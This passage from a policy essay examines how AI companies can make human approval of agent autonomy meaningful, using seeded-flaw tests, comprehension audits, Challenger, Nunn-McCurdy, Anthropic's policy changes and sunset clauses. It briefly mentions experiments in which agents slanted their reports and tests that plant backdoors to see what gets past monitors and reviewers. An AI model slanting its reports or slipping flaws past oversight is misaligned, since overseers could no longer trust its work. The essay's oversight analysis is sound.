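In both experiments the researchers introduced the bias, so the results don't show how often agents slant their reports unprompted. But they give another reason to take evidence directly from the logs. If agents tested the spending cap on the larger chip-hour budget in twelve ways, the head of research needs the log of all twelve tests and the pass criteria set before the first, because she would learn very little from a well-written account of the best three.

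### How little an approval rate proves

A low refusal rate can suggest rubber-stamping but does not prove it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of the prompts in which the agent asks permission to act, for example to run a command. The company warned that people who see many of these prompts stop paying close attention, and it introduced an automatic mode in which a classifier makes many of the decisions instead. Fatigue could explain the high approval rate, but most of the commands were presumably harmless, and an attentive user would approve those too.

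Suppose 5 of 100 requests for more autonomy are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those five and a careless one who refuses five at random both have a 95% approval rate, but the careless one has about a 77% chance of approving all five harmful requests.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the best-known case of this problem. It rules in secret on government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents and similar targets. From 1979 to 2012 it approved more than 33,900 applications and refused 11, and critics understandably called it a rubber stamp.

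Those totals counted only final applications. The government normally sends the court a draft about a week in advance. A staff lawyer reviews it, asks questions and writes an analysis for the judge, who may indicate that she wants more information, intends to add conditions or is unlikely to approve. The government can then change the application or withdraw it, and withdrawn drafts were not counted as refusals. In October 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that 24.4% of matters over a three-month period had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions.

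Later statistics include more of these outcomes. In 2017 the court approved 1,147 applications as proposed, modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 outright. Outright refusals made up 1.6% of the total, but modifications and refusals of both kinds made up 29%.

Frequent changes don't prove that review is good either. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four. They could question what was in an application but had little chance of noticing what the FBI had left out. The head of research is in the same position if the team chooses which tests go into the file.

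A company should therefore record what happens before the final decision, including which requests teams narrow or withdraw after reviewers question them. This record can show that someone is reading the files. To find out whether reviewers catch harmful requests, the company needs some cases where it already knows the right decision.

### Planting flaws among real cases

In a seeded-flaw test, someone plants known faults among real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. The US Transportation Security Administration does this at airports by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens while officers check real bags. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the tester but not to the laboratory, or face sanctions.

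Pistillo and colleagues propose two tests for AI companies. In the first, testers plant flaws, such as hidden backdoors in code, across agents' work and measure the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. In the second, they submit flawed proposals for decisions reserved for people and count how many the approvers override. Apollo has already run tests of this kind on the AI monitors for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, but nobody has published one for the human reviewers.

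To test whether the head of research is judging requests to raise the chip-hour budget, an embedded evaluator could copy a genuine request, introduce one flaw, and put the copy in the queue with the others. The copy might rest on tests of last year's model, or its log might omit the two days when monitoring was down. If she approves it, the evaluator cancels the change before the job scheduler raises any limit, and shows her the flaw. The evaluator also needs to count how many sound requests she refuses, because a reviewer could catch every flawed request by refusing them all.

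Catching all 30 planted flaws shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence. This is the same calculation used earlier for agents' clean test runs. The table gives the corresponding upper limits for other results.

| Flaws planted | Flaws missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

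A team that reviews 50 transcripts a week could have three planted among them without much disruption. At that rate, it would review 30 planted transcripts in ten weeks, but 300 would take nearly two years, and by then the company would have replaced its models several times. The head of research may see only 20 requests a year. Planting 30 more would make most of the requests she reviews fake, so seeded tests suit frequent, routine reviews much better than rare and important ones.

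The result of a test also depends on where the planted flaws enter the system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, the automatic filter passes half of the flagged ones on to people, and people catch 90% of what they see. A test that puts flaws straight into the reviewers' queue would show a 90% catch rate, while the whole system would catch about 40%. Airports have seen a similar gap. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock weapons or explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, not only how well officers read X-ray images.

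Reviewers probably do better on even a good test than they do in real reviews. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people are more careful when they suspect a test, and a flaw that a colleague invents in an afternoon may be easier to spot than one that a capable agent is trying to hide. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one. Somebody also has to use the results. In 2016, a GAO report urged the airport agency to make sure its testing data were complete and fully used.

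Planted cases can also reveal whether standards are slipping. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, collected 7,182 ratings of research ideas from 57 researchers. They included the same control idea repeatedly, and its score rose by 0.61 points over time. A company could resubmit an old borderline request every few months with only the names and dates changed. If reviewers refuse it in January and approve it in June, they have either learned something they should be able to explain or become more lenient.

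### Asking people to explain the work

A reviewer who doesn't understand the work can't spot a subtle flaw in it, and using AI may reduce that understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but this could have been due to chance. Senior researchers working in their own field might lose less understanding, but they also delegate much more than one short task.

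Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to independent auditors. The auditors would preferably come from outside the company and have long-term access to it. They choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe, partly at random and partly based on signs that people weren't paying attention. They study it before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.

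The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts perhaps ninety minutes. Contributors can use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. What they have to know depends on the subject:

- They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main research decisions.
- They need good familiarity with the findings and how they analysed them.
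- They don't have to explain the inner workings of a model beyond what the field understands.

For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one person at the meeting must be able to answer the auditors' questions. The auditors assess what people understood when they approved the work, not what they learned afterwards. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing the gaps, or a failure. A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including release for internal use. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require it to roll back affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold by default.

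Random audits find widespread problems easily but often miss rare ones. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 45 audits have a 90% chance.

No frontier company has tried any of this. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits with no binding consequences. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting onboarding auditors and giving them access. That is little time for a company of this size. It would be harder to find auditors who know the subject as well as the researchers do and don't depend on the company for work. The results might also be hard to interpret, since finding no gaps could mean that everyone understood their work or that the auditors asked the wrong questions.

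The proposal has auditors examine the people who did the work, but a checkpoint depends just as much on the person who approves it. A team could pass its audit even if the head of research who signed the request understood none of it. Auditors could question her in the same way, asking which test in the file worried her most and what would make her withdraw the permission. Even if she handled only 20 requests a year, examining her on four of them would take six hours and would probably reveal more than planting a few fake requests would.

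### Making someone answer for the decision

The easiest remedy is to make one named person accountable. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested the effect of accountability on students and airline pilots performing simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check that it was working correctly, and made fewer errors. That comparison doesn't prove that accountability caused the checking, because careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable.

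A follow-up experiment by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick in 2000 is more convincing because the researchers controlled what participants were accountable for. Making them answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. An AI company that wants the same effect should judge its approvers on whether their decisions were sound, not on how quickly they made them. Requiring written reasons helps, particularly if the approver records her initial view before reading the agent's recommendation. The Anthropic experiment suggests she may well still change her mind, but the change would at least be on record.

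Accountability can also fall on someone who had little real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. If the head of research has 200 requests, two paragraphs on each and no realistic way to refuse, putting her name on the decisions gives the company someone to blame but doesn't make the agents safer. Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping audit failures out of performance reviews and placing the consequences on the organisation. A fair arrangement would at least let the approver limit how many requests she takes on and leave the other authorizations switched off. She would probably still answer to the same executives for the pace of research.

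## Checkpoints under schedule and competitive pressure

An approver can read the whole file, understand the risk and still sign, because refusing would delay a launch or give a rival the lead. A company can also rewrite a rule shortly before it would have stopped something. Seeded-flaw tests and comprehension audits don't help much with either problem, because they measure only what reviewers notice and understand.

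### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters.

NASA had a thorough approval process in which contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly, and managers at successively higher levels reviewed the certificates. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that NASA had followed this process for Challenger's last flight. But it found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of review paperwork.

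The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal in time. In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The evidence was thin. The 53°F flight had the worst leak of soot past an O-ring, but a flight at 75°F had leaked too. NASA asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't.

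George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the recommendation appalled him. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch criterion the night before a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April if NASA accepted it. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour of it. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol recommended launching, while admitting that its data were inconclusive.

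Lund was used to showing NASA that the boosters were ready. He testified that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which his team couldn't do. No one had changed a written rule, but the burden of persuasion had moved from the people who wanted to launch to the people who wanted to wait. Lund realised this only days later. Under the usual burden, the same inconclusive data would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

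Hardy said he wouldn't recommend launching over the contractor's objection, and this safeguard worked in the narrow sense that NASA then needed Thiokol's agreement. But it only shifted the pressure to Thiokol, which was on the call with NASA, its customer.

### How damage became acceptable

NASA had known about the problem with the joint for years. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and Marshall engineers objected to the design in memos in 1978 and 1979. In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, inspectors found that hot gas, which should never have reached the O-rings, had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. Managers didn't report this at the top-level review for the next flight. The Rogers Commission found that as more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered "acceptable".

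In July 1985 NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters because of O-ring erosion. This was close to a default-off rule, since no shuttle could fly until somebody resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy, who was also responsible for having boosters ready to fly, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

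The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. When something departs from what people expected and nothing terrible happens, they start to treat it as normal and judge the next departure against it. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan usually studied corporate misconduct and expected to find it at NASA, but she concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules and that the waivers were a routine part of those rules.

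Some people think Vaughan's account is too lenient on the managers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, says some NASA and Thiokol staff were untruthful after the accident, though this doesn't show what they believed beforehand. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power, since managers with a schedule to keep had overruled their engineers.

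Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch well. Even Boisjoly had accepted flying with some erosion, as long as conditions stayed within past experience. Perrow's account fits the final evening better, because the engineers hadn't come to see a launch at 26°F as normal and said so for hours.

An AI company could drift in the same way. The first time agents exceed their 50-chip-hour limit, the team might stop all runs and investigate. By the fifth time, it might only log the incident. Approval criteria written in advance help too, because reviewers can compare later incidents with the original standard.

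### Defence programmes that must justify their survival

Congress has written the original standard into law for expensive weapons. The Nunn-McCurdy Act, which dates from 1982, applies when the cost per unit of a major defence programme rises past set thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), a "significant" breach is a rise of 15% over the current estimate or 30% over the original one, and a "critical" breach is a rise of 25% over the current estimate or 50% over the original.

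Until Congress added a comparison with the original estimate in the defence act for 2006, the Pentagon could avoid a breach by adopting a new, higher baseline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. An AI company would leave the same loophole if it measured each increase in an agent's budget from the current level.

Since 2009 a critical breach has also created a presumption that the programme will end unless the defence secretary certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. The Pentagon must also explain the root cause to Congress. Even if the programme survives, the Pentagon generally has to revoke an earlier approval, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015), and the programme must then be approved again for a stage it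 had already passed.

Most programmes continue after a Nunn-McCurdy breach. The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical and 13 significant breaches from 2007 to 2015. The watchdog group POGO, which wants a stricter law, reports that the Pentagon terminated only four of these 37 programmes through Nunn-McCurdy. Another POGO fact sheet gives one cancellation among the 24 critical breaches. The two figures conflict, although POGO cites the same 2016 report for both. Even if the higher figure is right, at least 20 of the 24 programmes with critical breaches continued.

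The decision on the Sentinel, a new intercontinental ballistic missile, is the best-known recent example. The Air Force reported a critical breach in January 2024. In July the Pentagon certified the programme anyway, at an estimated cost of about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate. It found no cheaper alternative that met the military's requirements. Because the military had written those requirements, this test is easier to pass than it sounds.

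The certification rule often changed programmes without fixing them. The Pentagon withdrew Sentinel's 2020 approval to enter full engineering development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme, which officials expected to delay it by several years. After the F-35 fighter's critical breach in 2010, the Pentagon extended the aircraft's development and didn't approve a new baseline until 2012, but POGO points out that overruns and long delays have continued. In its study of breaches since 1997, GAO counted 74 across 47 programmes, 18 of which had breached more than once.

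Breaches have become less common. The Pentagon averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. The threat of termination may have made managers more careful, but Congress also changed other acquisition rules in 2009, and a programme can avoid a breach by starting with a higher estimate.

The low termination rate is partly due to how the trigger is defined. Suppose a missile costs $10 billion to design and $50 million to build, and the Pentagon plans to buy 200. The average cost is $100 million each. If the Pentagon buys only 100, the average rises to $150 million, which is a critical breach even though neither the design cost nor the build cost has risen. The Congressional Research Service found that cuts of this kind had directly caused some breaches, and it would make little sense to cancel a programme for that reason alone.

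The review also tends to come late. More than half of the breaches from 2012 to 2021 occurred during production, when the Pentagon had already paid for most of the design. A Congressional Research Service report quoted by Inside Defense says analysts have complained that more than 300 days can pass between when a manager first correctly suspects a critical breach and the certification. An agent team could come to depend on a larger budget in far less time.

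### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had something like a presumption against going ahead. In version 2.2 of its policy, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The original policy's wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, was less direct: the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

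Version 3.0 removed the commitment. Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

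In its announcement Anthropic gives three further reasons:

- Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
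- The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules.
- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Co-founder Jared Kaplan said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Attack of the Fanboy. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also mentioned heightened competition.

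The collective action argument is coherent, and a pause by one company could well leave the world no safer. But losing ground to competitors was the most predictable drawback of pausing, and a commitment that lapses when competition gets fierce offers little protection. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

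Anthropic changed its policy before the old rule could constrain it, writing that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It could have defined the missing safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected this option as contrary to the policy's intent. Publishing the change was more honest than that, and much better than what happened at Thiokol, where managers reversed the burden of proof without noticing. The change still left agents and models with fewer restrictions than the company had promised.

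In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in November it used that freedom to delay training for six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. This suggests that investors don't always punish caution, though one day's share price is weak evidence. Amodei has also promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei would recognise when that point had come and then stop, which is a fair objection to any pause that depends on one executive's judgment at the time.

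### Exceptions for less cautious rivals

Two narrower commitments to delay remain in an appendix on competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and it can't yet make one as strong.

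Suppose two companies are level and neither knows how good the other's safeguards are. Under these terms neither has to wait, because neither has a clear lead or strong evidence that the other is safe, so development continues. This may well be the usual case, because companies keep such information secret and Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether a scenario applies.

Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 policies also had exceptions that depended on what rivals did, as do the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes that companies set a speed limit on their own progress, with a similar exception.

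| Policy | What relaxes the company's duty | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly | Consult governments and present the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Another developer reaches a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
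| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No clear lead, and no strong evidence that all competitors are safe | Approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, add no meaningful risk of severe harm and stay more protective than the rival |
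| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | None specified |
| Forethought's proposal | The speed limit would leave the company behind a less cautious competitor | The competitor must be "demonstrably" less cautious |

OpenAI's clause depends on a public release, which outsiders can check. That makes the clause hard to abuse but poorly suited to research automation, where the dangerous step may happen inside one company, and others might know of it only through rumour.

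Its last condition would help anywhere. Suppose company A waits 60 days before using a new model in research and company B waits 45. Under an exception without that condition, A could call B less cautious and cut its own wait to 40 days. A would then be the less cautious one, so B could cut its wait to 35, and so on. If A had to stay more protective than B, it would have to wait at least 46 days, and B would have no excuse to shorten its own wait.

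### Who approves, and who can change the rule

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The accident board recommended an independent engineering authority that alone could waive technical requirements, which would have prevented Mulloy from waiving the constraint on his own boosters. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

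A head of research who approves larger budgets for agents has much the same conflict as Mulloy, because she is also responsible for the pace of research. Someone whose budget and pay the board sets separately would be a better approver. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve Risk Reports, but the board and the Trust must also approve a report if comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Requiring higher approval for an exception is sensible because competitive pressure weighs most heavily on the executives, though Forethought's external sign-off would go further.

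Independent evidence helps even when the decision-maker can't realistically be fully independent. The defence secretary runs the department that wants the Sentinel missile, but a separate cost office in the Pentagon has to judge the new estimate. Officials could save Sentinel, but only with the 81% cost increase on the record.

Written reasons are less useful if they don't reach more senior managers. Thiokol faxed NASA a signed page of reasons for launching. Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to escalate the dispute. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy phoned the shuttle programme manager about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but didn't mention the argument over the O-rings because he considered it settled at his own level.

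Dissent got lost in the same way. At the end of the teleconference, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. The engineers who had objected most were sitting with the managers who had just overruled them. Marshall's director later testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. He said this in hindsight, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

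An AI company could require its request forms to list every named objection, with a written answer to each, so that the final approver sees them. Publishing the objections would add outside pressure. Anthropic lets external reviewers of its Risk Reports publish their disagreements, but redactions can remove the grounds for a conclusion, as they did in METR's assessment.

The applicant also shouldn't be able to change the rule. The Pentagon can't amend Nunn-McCurdy; only Congress can, and it had done so nine times by 2016. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. A 90-day notice period, with the old rule still covering any model already in training, would at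 least stop the company from loosening a rule to get a particular model through.

A rule that is hard to change can also protect a bad decision. Mulloy was right that NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joint, and he used this against the engineers who wanted one. The notice period should therefore apply only to loosening a rule, so that the company can tighten one immediately.

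## Whether sunset clauses make legislatures reconsider

Legislatures sometimes add sunset clauses to laws so that outdated ones don't stay in force simply because nobody repeals them.

When the end date arrives, the law can expire, or the legislature can renew it until a later date, with or without amendments. People often confuse these outcomes. A high renewal rate doesn't show that legislators renewed laws without reconsidering them, since many of the renewals may have changed the law considerably. A law may also expire because legislators failed to agree in time, rather than because they decided to end it.

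### How a sunset review works

Texas reviews its state agencies on a rotating schedule. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), an agency first evaluates itself. Staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission then analyse its performance and costs, and whether Texas still needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that the legislature continue, reform or abolish the agency. If legislators don't act, the agency ends automatically.

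Reviewers in other states do much the same. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists interviews with board members, staff and people in the regulated profession, as well as meeting minutes, financial audits and complaint records. Completing a review and acting on it can take several hundred to several thousand hours. The next end date is typically four to twelve years away.

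Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. By 2014 all but three states had passed one, though five had repealed theirs. As of 2010, ten states reviewed all their statutory agencies, eight reviewed only licensing and regulatory boards, and others reviewed particular agencies or let the legislature choose. Twelve states also had sunrise reviews, which are close to a default-off rule because people who want a new regulatory board must justify it before the state creates it.

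### The case for an end date

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing. This matters a great deal in the US Congress, where the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree to pass a law. Any one of them can therefore block the repeal of a permanent law or the renewal of a temporary one. Elbridge Gerry made a similar argument in the First Congress, when members debated whether a tax on imports should have an end date.

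A chamber that dislikes part of a temporary law can demand changes in return for renewing it. Legislators also know more at the second vote than at the first. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that Congress would have to reconsider the need for an army, and vote on it publicly, at least every two years. He added that the opposition could warn people if the majority went too far.

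Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially useful against newly recognised risks, because legislators know little about them when they first act. But he isn't sure Hamilton was right. An end date may make a law easier to pass, and legislators may debate renewals less carefully than new laws. A bad policy that couldn't have passed as a permanent law could then survive through repeated renewals.

Renewals also give interest groups a regular occasion to lobby. People who benefit from a law must ask for it again each time, and legislators can ask for something in return. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation, looked at nine countries and the EU and concluded that sunset and review clauses had done little to reduce regulation.

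They argue that this happens because an end date moves the burden of proof only formally. In practice it alerts what they call "anti-termination coalitions", the agencies, ministries and interest groups that originally supported the rule. These coalitions have expertise and a strong reason to fight, while officials who want less regulation rarely have equally strong allies. The review criteria matter too. When reviewers ask only whether a rule achieves its own goals, its supporters supply most of the evidence. Requiring reviewers to count the rule's burdens on everyone else as well gives opponents evidence to use.

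Legislatures sometimes put an end date on a law that nobody intends to end. The 2017 US tax cuts were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years with end dates and $2.2 trillion without them. Critics said at the time that Congress would probably extend the cuts, and in 2025 it made most of those for individuals permanent.

### What studies have found

Baugus and Bose counted 505 sunset reviews in 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21%. Ohio accounts for most of these because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states, legislatures ended 25 of 231, about 11%. Four of those states ended nothing in 48 reviews.

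In a sample of 15 reviews, which Baugus and Bose call unscientific, 12 led to renewal, and seven of those renewals came with significant changes or recommendations. Termination doesn't always end regulation. Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists because there were too few electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, to pay for a separate board. It then created an electrology committee under the Board of Nursing. A count of terminations would still include this case.

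Evidence on whether the reviews save money is mixed. A Nevada study estimated that Texas had saved about $27 for every dollar it spent on sunset reviews over 27 years. Jonathan Waller found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with sunset laws and those without. Baugus and Bose suggest that both findings could be right, if wasteful states were the most likely to adopt sunset laws and the reviews then reduced their spending to about the level of other states.

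Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, report a much larger effect. The *Journal of Regulatory Economics* published the study in 2025, and they released their data the following year. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, they used data on US states from 1963 to 2022 and separated three kinds of sunset law that earlier researchers had combined. Agency-based laws set end dates for agencies, and rule-based laws set them for individual regulations. Under executive-led laws, which Idaho has tried, the executive branch leads the process.

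They mainly compare growth in states that adopted a sunset law with growth in states that hadn't. If income per person rose from $40,000 to $50,000 in the first group and from $40,000 to $47,000 in the second, they would attribute the extra $3,000 to the sunset laws, assuming that both groups would otherwise have grown equally fast. Using real data, they estimate that sunset laws raised economic output per person by $14,000, or 59.8%. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt gives a lower figure of about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption.

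Even the lower figure is hard to believe. Closing or reforming a few licensing boards is very unlikely to make a state a quarter richer, and the assumption of equal growth is probably wrong for states that differ in many other ways. Quandt reports that the average shrinks considerably when he excludes badly matched states, and that the estimates for some groups of states are negative. He is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns on state policy. His position doesn't make the estimates wrong, but they need independent checking.

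The strongest result for a single state comes from Tennessee, where since 1991 new administrative rules have expired within about a year unless the legislature renews them. After the change, Tennessee's output per person was roughly $3,000 higher than that of a weighted mix of other states meant to resemble it. Similar estimates for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive.

Quandt's account of the timing is more useful than his dollar figures. He finds that gains tend to taper off about five years after adoption. He suggests that the first reviews clear out a backlog of obviously weak agencies, and that the survivors then learn how to pass reviews, which become routine. If that is right, an AI company shouldn't judge its sunset reviews by how well the first one goes.

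The Israeli parliament often uses temporary laws. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov reports that their share of all new laws rose from 3.49% in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of those he examined expired, which contradicts the common view that legislatures nearly always renew them. But he found that their use had little to do with trying out a policy and learning from the results. A law that deals with one year's shortage, for example, can expire on time without anyone asking whether it worked.

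An end date might also make opponents more willing to accept a law. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested this on 1,639 US adults. Each read one of 18 versions of a proposed law, which varied in topic (drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients), political slant, and whether the law had no end date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation. End dates didn't raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but didn't have the same effect on conservatives' support for liberal laws. The participants weren't legislators, and the experiment couldn't show what happens when a law comes up for renewal.

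Sunset clauses can also weaken the first debate on a law. In his foreword to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), a report for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, Lord Norton warns that legislators may take much on trust because they expect to review the law later. The later debate may then be short and poorly attended. The report, which focuses on terrorism and COVID-19 laws, concludes that sunset clauses work only if legislators draft them well and combine them with a substantive review. Among other measures, it suggests having an independent reviewer report to the legislature before it votes.

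### National emergencies: renewal by notice

A US president who declares a national emergency gains access to more than 130 special powers. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. Congress ended them with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which was also meant to stop future emergencies from staying in force after they were outdated.

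POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* lists three safeguards in the law. Each emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress would consider every six months whether to end it, and could end it at any time without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't bypass the president in this way, so ending an emergency now takes either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Congress has mostly ignored the six-month reviews.

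That leaves the yearly expiry, which a president can prevent by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary. Congress.wiki's *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026) records a March 2026 notice that extended an emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama declared in 2015. On the same day, the House received a notice about the trade deficit. The presiding officer sent it to two committees and ordered it printed.

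Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. It was still in force in June 2026, according to a list by the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute at New York University. Carter declared another emergency in April 1980. A 1981 order removed its restrictions but left the emergency in place, and the Brennan Center found no sign that anyone had ended or renewed it. Under the 1976 law it should have lapsed on its first anniversary, but apparently nobody recorded whether it did.

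Congress can still intervene. In early 2023 it passed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, and Joe Biden signed it that April, about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. Usually, though, a renewal only extends the expiration date. The president who uses the powers decides whether to keep them, without having to present new evidence or persuade anyone.

The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), which Representative Chip Roy introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, would require congressional approval of emergencies. Another reform bill would end an emergency unless Congress passed a law renewing it. Under either bill, a president would have to win votes in Congress, which would probably end many old emergencies that nobody cares enough to defend.

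### Section 702: amendments, stopgaps and a lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect foreigners' communications from US phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collected messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant. Members of both parties have tried to require one.

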